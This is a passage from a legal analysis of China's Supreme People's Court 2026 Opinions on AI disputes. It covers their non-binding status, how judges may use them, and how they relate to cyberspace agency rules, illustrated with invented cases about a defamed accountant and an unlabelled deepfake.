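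A user infringes copyright if they knew or should have known of the earlier work and generate something substantially similar without an excuse such as fair use. For example, a user who types "fox in winter" and gets an image much like an illustrator's drawing has a good defence, unless the original drawing is famous or the user also typed the illustrator's name.

### What the Cybersecurity Law adds

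The Cybersecurity Law is the only one of the eight statutes named in the preamble that has an article on AI. The NPCSC added this article, Article 20, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In Cowhig's translation, its first paragraph covers research, training data, computing power, ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision. Under the second paragraph, the state supports the use of AI and other new technologies to improve cybersecurity.

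Both paragraphs of Article 20 describe only what the state will do. The article imposes no duties on companies, gives individuals no rights, and provides no remedy for harm. A general clause elsewhere in the statute makes anyone who violates it and harms others civilly liable under the relevant laws. But the accountant can't use that clause to bring a claim under Article 20, because a chatbot company cannot violate an instruction to the state to support research.

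The SPC also did not name the Cybersecurity Law in Article 3, which lists the main statutes for deciding liability. The list is open-ended, so a judge may still consult that law, but the law contains no liability standard to apply.

The Cybersecurity Law serves mainly as background authority. The law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), describes it as one of the basic laws under which agencies have issued their AI rules. Zou Xuegeng, the law professor whose article Cowhig translates, argues that the law's new AI provision puts into statute a principle those rules had already established, that development and security deserve equal weight. The SPC used almost the same phrase in Article 1 of the Opinions, but it is so common in Chinese policy documents that the SPC could have taken it from many other sources.

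Some older parts of the law could matter more in a lawsuit than the AI article. Network operators, a category broad enough to include most chatbot companies, must keep network logs for at least six months and set up a system for receiving and promptly handling complaints about information security. If a company gave the accountant nowhere to complain, she could cite that as evidence of fault, though her claim would still rest on the Civil Code. The logs are less certain to help her, because the statute describes them as records of how a network operates and of security incidents. A company could comply without saving any of its chatbot's answers.

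## Do the Opinions bind lower courts?

The Opinions do not formally bind lower courts. A judge must base a civil judgment on a statute or another text with legal force, and the Opinions have no legal force of their own. In practice, most judges will probably follow them, because the courts that hear appeals will be reading the same document and much of it restates statutes that judges have to apply anyway.

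### The SPC's power to interpret statutes

The SPC's power to write general rules comes from the legislature. In June 1981 the NPCSC passed a resolution under which it interprets a statute when the text needs further clarification or additions, and the SPC interprets statutes on questions about their specific application in court work. The boundary is hard to find, since most questions about applying a statute are also questions about what it means. Article 18 of the Organic Law of the People's Courts, the statute on how the courts are set up, repeats the SPC's power.

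Article 119 of the Legislation Law also limits the SPC's interpretations. They must mainly address specific statutory articles and be consistent with the purpose, principles and original intent of the legislation. If a provision's meaning needs further clarification, or new circumstances have made it necessary to clarify which law applies, the SPC should ask the NPCSC for an interpretation or propose a new law or an amendment.

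AI looks like an obvious case of new circumstances, but the SPC seldom takes this route in civil law. It did so in 2014, when it asked the NPCSC whether parents could give a child a surname that neither of them had. The NPCSC answered that they need a legitimate reason, such as taking a grandparent's surname.

Article 119 also bars all other courts from issuing interpretations, but they still write their own guidance. Finder notes that lower courts may supplement the SPC's policy documents, as the Shanghai high court did after the SPC issued opinions on the city's free trade zone in 2019. A provincial high court could do the same for AI, for example by suggesting how many days a chatbot company should have to respond to a complaint. Such guidance would have even less formal weight than the Opinions.

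### What counts as a judicial interpretation

The SPC's provisions on judicial interpretation work, issued in 2007 and amended in 2021, allow five forms:

- an interpretation (解释), on how to apply a particular statute or handle a class of cases;
- provisions (规定), which set out norms that courts need for their work, based on the spirit of the legislation;
- rules (规则), which regulate how courts conduct trials and enforce judgments;
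- a reply (批复), which answers a question from a high court about applying the law;
- a decision (决定), which amends or repeals an earlier interpretation.

Opinions are not on the list, although they once served as interpretations. In 1988 the SPC issued 200 articles of "opinions" on the General Principles of Civil Law, a predecessor of the Civil Code, and courts applied them as a binding judicial interpretation until the Code replaced them in 2021. The SPC left out "opinions" when it first listed the permitted forms of interpretation in 1997.

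An interpretation must also go through a stricter procedure. The drafters must send the text to the relevant bodies of the NPC or its Standing Committee for comment, and the SPC's adjudication committee must adopt it in full session. The SPC then publishes it as a formal announcement with a Fashi number. Public consultation is optional but common for important texts. Before issuing an interpretation on labour disputes in August 2025, the SPC consulted legislative bodies, government agencies and social organisations several times and asked the public for comments, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Labor Dispute Interpretation II and the Work of the Supreme People's Court*. The SPC did not ask the public for comments on the AI rules.

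The Fafa number is the clearest sign that the SPC did not intend the Opinions as an interpretation. People's Court Daily reports that a member of the adjudication committee also called them a "normative document" during the review. In the preamble, the SPC says their purpose is to guide courts at all levels, which is fairly mild language. By contrast, Finder quotes a 2015 document on domestic violence in which the SPC, the prosecutors and two ministries told courts to "please implement conscientiously".

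Much of Part Two nevertheless reads like an interpretation. In Article 4 the SPC tells courts to "support" certain claims, and in Article 5 it lists acts that judges "should" treat as invasions of privacy. The SPC uses the same wording in its interpretations. One could argue that Article 119 of the Legislation Law defines an interpretation by its content, so a text that explains how to apply Civil Code articles is an interpretation whatever its title. But then the SPC would have issued an interpretation without following the required procedure, so the argument would not help show that the Opinions bind judges.

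### Did the SPC have to file the Opinions?

Under Article 119, when the SPC publishes an interpretation of how to apply the law, it must file it with the NPCSC within 30 days. The article does not mention other SPC guidance, so on the ordinary reading the SPC did not have to file the Opinions.

Filing allows the NPCSC's staff to review an interpretation for conflicts with statutes, and members of the public can ask them to do so. Under a 2003 interpretation, courts generally treated a debt that one spouse took on during a marriage as a debt of both. Many divorced people, most of them women, became liable for loans they had known nothing about. Hundreds of people asked the NPCSC to review the rule, and in January 2018 the SPC largely reversed the presumption for debts beyond a household's everyday needs.

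Someone who thinks Article 7 of the Opinions protects chatbot companies too much has no equally clear way to challenge it. The legislature does supervise the SPC's work in general. On 17 July 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, reported on that work to the NPC's Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor. The legislature's staff may also have commented on the draft, as Finder surmises. But neither general supervision nor comments on a draft oblige anyone to answer a citizen who thinks an article conflicts with the Civil Code.

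### Why did the adjudication committee review guidance?

The SPC's adjudication committee, which consists of the court's president, its vice-presidents and some of its senior judges, reviewed the Opinions article by article. This review does not show that the Opinions have a status similar to that of a judicial interpretation. The committee must approve every judicial interpretation, but under the Organic Law it also has the tasks of summing up trial experience and discussing other major questions about the courts' work, and guidance on a new class of disputes fits either task.

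The SPC's Party Group, its leadership body within the Communist Party, could have approved the Opinions instead of the adjudication committee. Finder explains that each body approves some policy documents. Finder presumes that the Opinions went to the committee because they deal with substantive law rather than broader policy. Drafters usually attach a background paper so that committee members can judge the political and legal implications of each provision.

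The committee's approval did not change the legal status of the Opinions, but it probably gave them more authority among judges. The committee also decides difficult cases within the SPC, so a lower-court judge can reasonably expect its members to follow the Opinions' interpretation of the Civil Code in an AI dispute, unless their views have changed.

### The 2022 opinions on courts' own use of AI

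The SPC used the same form in December 2022 for its opinions on the judicial use of AI, numbered Fafa [2022] No. 33. These opinions bind differently because the SPC addressed them to courts as organisations. It wanted courts to have AI support for every stage of their work by 2030, and to greatly reduce the time judges spend on routine tasks. It also prohibited AI products that violate laws or regulations. Under another principle, AI must never replace the judge, however advanced it becomes, and its output can only serve as a reference.

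The SPC can check whether a high court has installed a transcription system and press the court's president if it hasn't. A litigant can do much less with the 2022 opinions. If the accountant discovered that a judge had copied an AI-written draft into the judgment against her, she could cite the principle that AI must not replace judges. But to overturn the judgment, she would need a ground in the Civil Procedure Law, such as a serious procedural violation or an error in applying the law.

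The 2026 document is much more useful to her because it deals with the questions a court must answer in her case. Both documents open with political guidance, which is typical of the SPC's policy opinions. According to Finder, who analysed two opinions from 2019, the SPC uses such openings to tell lower courts the political goals and to show the Party's political and legal hierarchy that it is in line with current policy. Most of what follows the opening in the 2026 Opinions could have appeared in a judicial interpretation. A reader can therefore tell little from the title "opinions" or the Fafa prefix about how useful a document will be in a lawsuit.

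### What can a judgment cite?

In a Chinese civil judgment, the judges give their reasons in a part that begins "this court holds" (本院认为), then list the legal provisions they rely on, and then state the order. The SPC's 2009 provisions on citation, a judicial interpretation, regulate that list. A civil judgment must rest on statutes, NPCSC interpretations or judicial interpretations, and it can also cite applicable administrative and local regulations. The Opinions are none of these, so judges cannot include them in that list.

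Judges can refer to the Opinions in the reasons for a judgment. Article 6 of the 2009 provisions lets them reason from other normative documents after checking that these are lawful and valid. In theory, a county judge could find an SPC document unlawful and refuse to use it, though this is hard to imagine.

The SPC's 2018 guidance on reasoning in judgments expressly allows judges to support their reasoning with SPC normative documents that are not interpretations. It lists these documents alongside the SPC's guiding cases, common sense, trade practice, folk customs, legislative materials and prevailing academic opinion. On paper, then, the Opinions have about the same standing as a respected textbook, although they come from the country's highest court.

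The SPC explained this distinction in 2019, when it published a 130-article summary of a national conference on civil and commercial trials. It told courts that the summary was not a judicial interpretation and could not be the basis of a judgment, but that they could use it to explain how the law applied. Finder wrote in an older post that courts do not cite normative documents in judgments, though judgments should be consistent with them. The statement that courts do not cite them is now too strict, because a judge can name the Opinions when giving reasons for a judgment.

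| Text | Can a civil judgment rest on it? | How a judge uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | Yes | Must apply it |
| Judicial interpretation | Yes | Must apply it, and cites it together with the statute |
| The Opinions | No | May use them in the reasons |
| SPC guiding case | No | Should follow it in a similar case and mention it in the reasons |
| Reference case in the People's Court Case Database | No | Should search for one and consult it |
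| Typical case | No | May consult it |

The rules are stricter in criminal cases. A conviction must be based on a statute, an NPCSC interpretation or a judicial interpretation, so no court can convict someone under Article 20 of the Opinions. Finder notes that Article 20 creates no new crime and refers only to situations that existing law already punishes.

### Example: the accountant's judgment

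Suppose the accountant sues over the 60,000-yuan contract that she lost in the earlier example while the chatbot company was ignoring her notice. The central passage of an invented judgment could read as follows:

> This court holds that the statement was false and damaged the plaintiff's reputation. The notice of 10 March contained preliminary evidence and the plaintiff's real identity. Under Article 7 of the Supreme People's Court's Opinions, a provider that fails to take necessary measures promptly after such a notice should be liable for the harm. This court also considered the factors in Article 3 of the Opinions. The accusation was serious, the defendant had the technical means to block it, and the defendant offered no reason for waiting 41 days. The defendant was therefore at fault, and a prompt response would have prevented the plaintiff's loss. This court orders the defendant to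 pay the plaintiff 60,000 yuan under Articles 1024, 1165(1) and 1182 of the Civil Code.

Article 1024 protects reputation, Article 1165(1) makes the company liable for fault, and Article 1182 covers financial loss from a violation of personal rights. The court could reach the same result without citing the Opinions, because ignoring a well-documented complaint for 41 days is careless by almost any standard. The Opinions give the judge a recognised way to explain why the delay was careless.

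If the judge had put Article 7 of the Opinions in the final list instead of the Civil Code, the judgment would have the wrong legal basis. The company could raise this on appeal but would probably gain little, because a Chinese appeal court can correct a flaw in the application of the law and still uphold a judgment whose result is right.

### Some articles leave judges less choice

Judges have little choice but to follow the Opinions where the SPC restated a statute. If a judge ordered a chatbot company to pay for a false statement when the company was not at fault, the judgment would violate the Civil Code as well as Article 3 of the Opinions. Judges have equally little choice about following the consent rule in Article 6, because it comes from the PIPL.

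The lists of factors depend more on the SPC's own authority. No statute requires a judge to consider how autonomous an AI system is, or what uses a person could have expected when posting something online, so leaving out one of these factors does not break the law. The omission could still weaken the ruling on appeal if that factor would have changed the result.

Judges have the most freedom when a model generates a falsehood on its own, because the SPC applied the notice rule to these cases only by analogy. A judge could reject the analogy and decide the whole case under Article 1165(1), holding that the company was careless before anyone complained. Until someone with authority decides whether the SPC had the power to draw the analogy, the judge can defend this approach with the text of the Code.

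### Appeals, retrials and transfers

Under China's constitution, higher courts "supervise" lower courts, whereas higher prosecutors' offices "lead" lower ones. The SPC is therefore not supposed to tell a county judge how to decide a particular case. In a 2010 document on relations between court levels, the SPC listed the ways it guides lower courts' work, including deciding cases, issuing interpretations and normative documents, publishing guiding cases and training judges.

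Appeals are the main way to correct a judge who ignores the Opinions. A party normally has 15 days to appeal, and the higher court can change a judgment that applied the law wrongly. Ignoring the Opinions is not by itself an error of law, so the losing party has to argue that the judge misapplied the Civil Code and use the Opinions to show the correct reading. If the appeal judges accept that reading, the practical result is much the same as if the Opinions were binding.

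Once a judgment is final, a party usually has six months to ask for a retrial. One ground is a definite error in applying the law. The SPC's judicial interpretation on civil procedure lists errors such as using a statute that plainly does not fit the case or clearly contradicting the legislature's intent. Departing from SPC guidance is not on the list. Baidu has applied for a retrial of the case it lost to the lawyer Li Xiaoliang. It could cite Article 7 to argue that it was not liable before it received a notice, but it would still have to show that the Nanjing courts misapplied the Civil Code.

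Consistency will depend mostly on the intermediate and high courts, because few cases reach the SPC. The SPC's case intake fell by 16.5% in 2025, while the number of cases in courts nationwide rose by 10.8%. Two high courts can interpret Article 7 differently for years before a suitable case reaches the SPC.

Transferring a case to a higher court can settle a legal question sooner. The Opinions provide for such transfers, and the SPC had already asked for more of them in 2023, including for new and complicated cases and cases where courts in the area seriously disagree about the law. If a county court transferred the accountant's case to the intermediate court, that court would hold the first trial and the high court would hear any appeal. The high court's judgment would not formally bind courts in later cases, but judges throughout the province would have good reason to follow it, since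 the high court could hear appeals or retrial applications from many of their decisions.

### Guidance through cases and answers

The SPC wants courts to make full use of the People's Court Case Database in AI disputes. The database has been open to the public since February 2024, and the SPC approves the cases that go into it. Under the SPC's May 2024 rules, judges should search it for similar cases before deciding. They cannot use a reference case as the legal basis of a judgment, but if a party relies on one, the court has to address it in its reasons.

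No such duty to respond applies specifically to the Opinions. Once the SPC has put a few chatbot judgments into the database, the accountant's lawyer may therefore get further with one of them than with Article 7. A judge can more easily disregard a general instruction to be "prudent" than a judgment on nearly the same facts. The SPC can also refine its position by adding cases one by one, without reissuing the Opinions.

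Guiding cases have more authority than typical cases, because the SPC has told courts since 2010 that they "should refer to" guiding cases in similar cases. Typical cases are far more numerous. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, the SPC issued or helped to issue almost two dozen groups of them in November and December 2025 alone. Their authority also depends on which court selected them. National Law Review warns that the Beijing Internet Court's eight typical cases on AI may have limited authority, except for the two that the SPC had also designated as typical.

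The SPC publishes selected answers from the Court Answers Platform, which it launched in July 2023, but they are only for reference. A judge in a small court where no colleague has handled an AI case may still treat an answer from the SPC's Research Office as decisive. Finder writes that the SPC's policy is for the platform and the case database to work together as a single source of guidance.

### Judges' careers

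Under the Judges Law, a Chinese judge's annual assessment focuses on trial work. It affects pay and promotion and, in bad cases, can lead to dismissal. Courts have long tracked how often a higher court changes a judge's decisions or sends them back, which makes it risky for a judge to depart from guidance that the appeal judges are likely to follow. This pressure may have eased a little since December 2024, when the SPC announced that it would stop ranking the provincial high courts on their trial data and told courts to drop unreasonable assessments of judges.

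Judges also face supervision before they issue a judgment. If a draft may conflict with earlier judgments in similar cases, the court's president or a division head can ask the panel to report on it. They can also send the case to a meeting of judges or to the court's adjudication committee. The panel has to follow the committee's decision. A judge who wants to reject the SPC's analogy in Article 7 might therefore have to persuade several senior colleagues first.

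The SPC's 2015 rules on judicial responsibility give some protection to judges who disagree in good faith. Judges are not held responsible for a wrongly decided case merely because they understood a legal provision differently, provided they can reasonably explain their view. A judge who departs from the Opinions and gives careful reasons should therefore be safe from discipline, although a reversal may still look bad in the judge's assessment.

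### Are the Opinions law in all but name?

Commentators mostly agree on the Opinions' legal status but differ on how much weight to give their practical effect. Finder describes SPC opinions in general as policy documents "without the force of law", but expects judgments to be consistent with them. Zhao attributes "significant practical authority" to the AI rules and says they matter well before anyone sues, because a company's records, safeguards and handling of complaints may later affect whether a court holds it liable. If companies change their behaviour on their lawyers' advice, the Opinions will have an effect regardless of the rules on citing them.

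Fang makes the strongest claim, writing that China has entered a stage of uniform judicial rules for AI and that the Opinions give courts a standard that goes far beyond guidance in individual cases. That claim was premature ten days after publication. Sun is more cautious and expects that the rules will need a series of typical cases to give them substance. Sun's view fits better with how Chinese courts work, because a judge can quote the factors in Article 3 and still decide either way.

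The articles that restate a statute can fairly be called "law in all but name", but the phrase overstates the force of the rest. A judge may lawfully reject the SPC's reading of the notice rule, but could not do so if the SPC had put the same words in a valid judicial interpretation. The weaker form also helps the SPC, which can influence thousands of courts without having to file the text for review.

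The SPC can still make a single point binding without rewriting all 24 articles. If courts keep disagreeing about whether a prompt response to a notice fully protects a chatbot company, a high court can formally ask the SPC how to apply the Civil Code. If the SPC issued its reply as a Fashi document, the reply would be a judicial interpretation. Judges across China would have to apply it, and the SPC would have to file it with the NPCSC.

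## How do the Opinions fit with China's administrative AI rules?

The CAC and other agencies set rules for AI companies before any harm occurs, and punish those that disobey. Courts decide afterwards whether one party must compensate another, apologise or stop the infringement. The Opinions leave every agency rule in force, though the SPC named none of them in the preamble or in Article 3. A judge deciding whether a company was careless will still want to know what its regulators required. The Opinions and the agency rules mostly fit together, but they conflict over whether a chatbot company is the producer of what its chatbot writes.

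### The main rules

Chambers lists five sets of agency rules written for AI or algorithms. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for using AI and similar techniques to make or alter text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes.

| Rules on | Issuer | Rank | In force since | Core duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC and three other agencies | Departmental rule | 1 March 2022 | File the algorithm; let users turn off personalised recommendations; avoid unreasonable price differences |
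| Deep synthesis | CAC and two other agencies | Departmental rule | 10 January 2023 | Check users' identities; prompt them to get consent before altering someone's face or voice; label content that could mislead |
| Generative AI services | CAC and six other agencies | Departmental rule | 15 August 2023 | Use lawful training data; pass a security assessment; handle complaints; stop illegal content |
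| Labelling of AI-generated content | CAC and three other agencies | Normative document, below a departmental rule | 1 September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden labels in the file's data; platforms must check for them |
| Human-like interactive AI | CAC and four other agencies | Departmental rule | 15 July 2026 | Meet extra safety duties for AI that imitates a person and offers continuing emotional interaction |

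Agencies have added narrower rules too. Measures on facial recognition took effect in June 2025. The law firm Merits & Tree lists several more in its monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (May 2026), including ten agencies' trial measures on ethics reviews and a policy document on AI agents from the CAC and two other agencies. New rules on selling goods by livestream also cover AI-generated presenters, according to the digest's January 2026 issue.

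Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots, must complete an algorithm filing and a security assessment before launch. Regulators can later ask where the training data came from. Chambers notes that companies generally give this information to the authorities, not to the public. The accountant whom a chatbot falsely called a convicted fraudster therefore cannot simply look it up.

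The penalties in the agency rules are light because a departmental rule can impose only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. For example, a company that fails to file a recommendation algorithm faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. For heavier penalties, agencies have to rely on statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law and the PIPL.

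### What can each side do?

Agencies can act against far more AI products in a few months than any court could through lawsuits. According to Merits & Tree's July issue, the CAC's Party counterpart announced in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. These figures count enforcement actions, and the harm those actions prevented is unknown.

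Pricing algorithms show how the roles of regulators and courts differ. Fang recalls that the 2022 algorithm rules were already meant to stop companies from using customers' data to charge some of them more. In the Opinions, the SPC confirmed that customers can sue over unreasonable price differences that cause them loss. For example, a travel app might charge a loyal customer 680 yuan for a hotel room that it offers to new customers for 520. A regulator can make the app change its pricing for everyone, while a court can order it to pay that customer the 160 yuan difference.

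The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban on unfair automated pricing, so the SPC did not have to base such claims on an agency rule, which judges can use only in their reasoning.

### Example: an unlabelled deepfake

In this invented example, an online seller uses an AI app to make a video in which a well-known cardiologist appears to recommend a food supplement. The app adds no label, visible or hidden. The seller posts the video on a short-video platform without declaring that AI made it, and 40 people buy the supplement for 300 yuan each.

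The cardiologist complains to the CAC and the local market regulator, and also sues.

| Party | What agencies can do | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Fine it for false advertising; refer a suspected crime to the police | Order it to compensate the cardiologist and the buyers |
| App company | Order it to add labels; warn it or suspend the service | Order it to pay if its fault contributed to the harm |
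| Video platform | Order it to check uploads and warn viewers | Order it to pay if it ignored the cardiologist's notice |

The app company broke at least two administrative rules by not prompting the seller to tell the cardiologist and get separate consent, and by not labelling the video. The seller also broke the labelling measures by not declaring the use of AI. Because the video had no hidden label and the seller made no declaration, the platform had to warn viewers only if it found other signs that AI had made the video.

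Agencies do pursue such cases. The February 2026 issue of the Merits & Tree digest reports that cyberspace authorities cracked down on false information spread without AI labels. The June issue mentions that police penalised a person for using AI to fake an interview with a police officer in order to attract customers.

In court, the cardiologist's claim against the seller does not depend on the label. The seller used a recognisable face without consent, which violates the cardiologist's right to their likeness under the Civil Code even if the video is clearly marked as AI-generated. The label matters more to the buyers, who must show that the seller deceived them. 刘 reports that the Opinions support punitive damages when faking a celebrity endorsement with AI amounts to fraud. Under the consumer statute, each buyer could claim a 300 yuan refund plus three times the price, or 900 yuan. The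 total for all 40 buyers would be 48,000 yuan.

Suppose the court also awards the cardiologist 20,000 yuan and the market regulator fines the seller 200,000 yuan. The fine goes to the state. Under Civil Code Article 187, it does not reduce what the seller owes the victims, and their compensation comes first if the seller cannot pay everything. A seller with 80,000 yuan would pay the victims 68,000 and have 12,000 left for the fine. This priority helps victims less if the agency collects the fine before anyone wins a judgment.

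A CAC penalty decision can help the cardiologist in court. Under the SPC's judicial interpretation on civil procedure, courts presume that facts recorded in an official document are true unless the other side disproves them. If the decision records that the app added no label, the cardiologist does not have to prove that. The court must still decide whether the missing label contributed to the harm.

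If the app had instead worked properly and the seller had removed the visible label, the seller would have broken the ban on removing labels, and the app company would be much less responsible. The labelling measures also let an app supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one. The company must first make clear in an agreement that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep records for at least six months of who received the file. Those records could help a victim identify an anonymous seller.

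### Does breaking an agency rule prove fault?

A company's breach of an agency rule is good evidence of fault but not conclusive. The Civil Code has no general rule that a company is at fault whenever it commits such a breach. Under Article 1222, however, a court presumes that a hospital was at fault if it broke laws, departmental rules or other standards for treating patients. The legislature has not written a similar article for AI companies, and the SPC could not add one in guidance.

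The Guangzhou Internet Court relied on agency rules to find fault in February 2024. An AI service had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission from the copyright holder. The company had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures. The generative AI and deep synthesis rules require these measures, and the court found that by omitting them the company had failed to take reasonable care. It awarded 10,000 yuan.

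Courts could easily consider compliance with agency rules under the harm-prevention factor in Article 3 of the Opinions, though the article does not list compliance as its own factor for judging fault. A company would struggle to argue that a precaution was unreasonable when regulators had required the whole industry to take it.

The plaintiff also has to connect the breach to the harm. If the chatbot company never filed its algorithm, the accountant can show that it broke a rule, but a filing would probably not have stopped the chatbot from inventing her conviction. The lack of a complaints channel would help her case much more. The generative AI measures require companies to provide one, and if she spent three weeks looking for somewhere to report the false answer, the breach directly prolonged the harm.

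Agency rules can also help her work out which documents to ask the court for. Under these rules, the company should have a security assessment and, if it is required to file, information about its training data. If the company says that a required record does not exist, it admits a breach.

### Is compliance a defence?

Following every agency rule helps a company defend itself in court, but it is not a complete defence. Liang advises AI providers to prepare for lawsuits by keeping incident logs, old versions of their user warnings and a documented process for handling complaints. These records can be evidence that a company took care, or that it didn't, for example if the incident log contains six earlier complaints about invented criminal records.

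How much compliance helps a defendant depends on the purpose of the duty. A visible label makes viewers less likely to believe a fake video, so it can weaken a claim over damage to reputation, but it does not create consent to use someone's face. An agency's acceptance of a filing is even weaker evidence, because the agency does not examine every answer the model could give.

For example, in February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on generative AI for companies to use in their security assessments. One test required reviewers to check answers to at least 1,000 questions, of which 90% had to be acceptable, so a model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. Passing is some evidence of the company's general precautions, but it shows very little about whether the company should have prevented one false answer about an accountant.

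A court can also require more than the agency rules do, because under Article 3 of the Opinions judges consider what was technically possible. But they will probably be reluctant to invent expensive precautions.

### What did the Hangzhou court make of the rules?

The Hangzhou Internet Court used the generative AI measures to help decide how much care a company owed a user after its chatbot gave the user false information about a university. The measures regulate generative AI as a service offered to the public, which fits the court's view that the chatbot was not a product and that liability depended on fault. Liang reports that the court distinguished three obligations, and describes its approach as strict on illegal content and transparency but "pragmatic on accuracy".

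In practice, a company must screen strictly for content the law prohibits, clearly warn users about the service's limits, and take reasonable technical steps to make its answers reliable. The university error came under the last obligation.

That approach follows the wording of Article 4 of the measures, which requires effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability. The CAC's April 2023 draft went much further by requiring generated content to be "true and accurate". If that requirement had survived, every hallucination would have broken an agency rule. The Hangzhou user would then have had a stronger argument on fault, though he might still have lost because he couldn't prove harm.

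The judgment therefore drew on the measures as a source of standards for care, but did not treat compliance as automatic immunity. Liang expects courts to compare companies' conduct more often with the measures and with national standards on labelling, transparency and security. If they do, agencies will influence civil liability each time they update a technical standard, even though they cannot change the Civil Code.

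### Who is the producer of a chatbot's answer?

Article 9 of the generative AI measures gives providers the legal responsibility of "producers of online information content". The term comes from the CAC's rules on online content, in force since March 2020. Those rules define a producer as anyone who makes, copies or publishes content online, and forbid producers from making content that defames people or violates their privacy.

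A newspaper is a producer, so if it invents a fraud conviction for the accountant, it cannot defend itself by saying that she had not yet complained. But under Article 7 of the Opinions, a chatbot company becomes liable when it fails to act in time after a notice, much like a platform that hosts other people's posts. The same false answer could therefore breach the company's duty as a producer on the day it appears, but the company would owe compensation only if it ignored a later complaint.

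One way to reconcile the two articles is to read Article 9 as a rule about responsibility to regulators. On this reading, the CAC can penalise a company for an answer even if a court would not order it to pay damages. The text supports this reading. The CAC's 2023 draft would have made providers responsible as producers of the content their products generated, but the final version added "in accordance with law" and tied the responsibility to online information security duties. A departmental rule also cannot create a new standard of civil liability. Chambers describes a similar separation in intellectual property, where the definitions in AI regulation do not carry over into the statutes.

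This separation is the easiest way to defend the SPC's choice. It also fits the drafters' reasoning in People's Court Daily, which does not rely on a company's status under the agency rules. But the rule against defamatory content is partly meant to protect people such as the accountant, so it would be odd if a judge had to ignore that rule when deciding whether the company took enough care.

Chinese lawyers had proposed another solution before the Opinions. Zhong Lun (2024) described ChatGPT as both a content producer and a content platform, with duties in both roles. In a lawsuit, the company's role could depend on who caused the falsehood. The company would resemble a platform if a rival deliberately prompted the chatbot to defame the accountant, and a producer if the chatbot generated the story without such prompting.

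The SPC did not adopt this division, because Article 7 applies the notice rule to both situations. The law professor Xu Minchuan and the Nanjing courts were closer to it in the lawyer Li Xiaoliang's case against Baidu, because they stressed that Baidu's own software had produced the falsehood. A judge could still follow them by counting the company's role as producer among the reasons to find fault under Article 3, even before a notice. That would give Article 9 some effect in civil cases without making companies liable for every error. It works only if the notice rule is not a complete safe harbour, and the Opinions are unclear on that point.

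The Hangzhou approach instead divides a company's duties by type of content. The company would have a strict duty to block prohibited content and a milder duty to improve accuracy. This works for the error about the university campus, which is inaccurate but not otherwise illegal, but less well for an invented conviction, which is also defamatory.

According to Cheng, Zhou Jiahai pointed out that a chatbot company cannot review every answer in advance. This also distinguishes it from a newspaper, whose editors choose each story. The agency rules do not treat providers only as producers. Article 14 of the generative AI measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Article 7 of the Opinions uses similar words about stopping generation, but the duty begins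 with a notice from the victim rather than the provider's own discovery. If the CAC had already warned the company about the false answer, the accountant could argue that the company knew about the problem before she wrote.

Criminal courts have had to decide a related question, whether the people behind an AI service count as makers of its content. A trial court convicted two people behind a companion chatbot of making obscene material for profit, although the model wrote the text in conversations with users. Merits & Tree calls this China's first case of an AI provider receiving a prison sentence over pornography, and an appeal court heard it in January 2026. The conviction does not decide what "producer" means in a civil case, because criminal and civil law have different purposes and tests of fault.

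Scholars had not settled the question a few months before the Opinions. In April 2026, Yang Dong, Li Mingxuan and colleagues at Renmin University listed the lack of rules for new kinds of platform and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for harmful content as challenges in *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*. The best reading of the existing texts is that Article 9 creates duties to regulators, and that judges may consider those duties when assessing fault. The SPC did not say this in the Opinions, so a company cannot rely on it with confidence.

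### Cooperation between courts and agencies

Part Five of the Opinions calls for courts to work with other state bodies. Zhao names cyberspace regulators, the police, prosecutors and market regulators, and says the aim is to combine industry self-regulation, administrative supervision and judicial protection. According to People's Court Daily, courts should also work with the agencies in charge of each industry, mediation organisations and experts to settle disputes early, including through mediation before trial.

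Judges in Beijing had asked for something similar a year earlier. China Daily's *Judges call for joint oversight of AI expansion* (2025) reports that Zhao Changxin of the Beijing Internet Court suggested that courts promptly pass problems they find in AI cases to the authorities for cyberspace, policing, market regulation and intellectual property. Chinese courts can already do this through a judicial recommendation (司法建议), a formal letter that suggests how an agency or company should fix a problem. A court cannot use it to order a regulator to impose a penalty.

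Shanghai is an early example of cooperation on a narrower problem, the use of AI to fake evidence for refund or compensation claims. In October 2025 the city's market regulator, high court, prosecutors, police and four other bodies jointly issued opinions on claims made for profit. These opinions list faking evidence and inventing facts as signs of such claims. The police also work with other agencies to pursue people who use AI to fake evidence, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), the market regulator's reply to a member of the city's legislature.

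Cooperation could be just as useful against AI companies. If the accountant's lawsuit reveals that a chatbot's complaints button never worked, the judgment will compensate only her. But the court could pass the finding to the CAC, which would give the regulator a reason to make the company fix the button for everyone else.

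## What did the court leave undecided, and did it go beyond existing law?

The SPC deliberately left undecided whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether a developer infringes copyright by training a model on other people's works without permission. Elsewhere it stretched existing statutes, most clearly when it applied the notice rule to falsehoods that a chatbot generates on its own. Whether it stretched that rule too far depends on how judges read Article 7 of the Opinions.

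Zhou Jiahai, Si Yanli and other drafters explained the two gaps in a commentary that came out on the same day as the Opinions. An Ranran (2026) summarises the commentary for the business news outlet Yicai in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*.

### Can AI-generated content have copyright?

The drafters read Article 3 of the Copyright Law as requiring a work to be a human creation, to be original, and to have some form of expression. An AI-generated picture clearly meets the third requirement. The dispute is over whether the person who typed the prompt created the picture, and whether that person contributed anything original to it.

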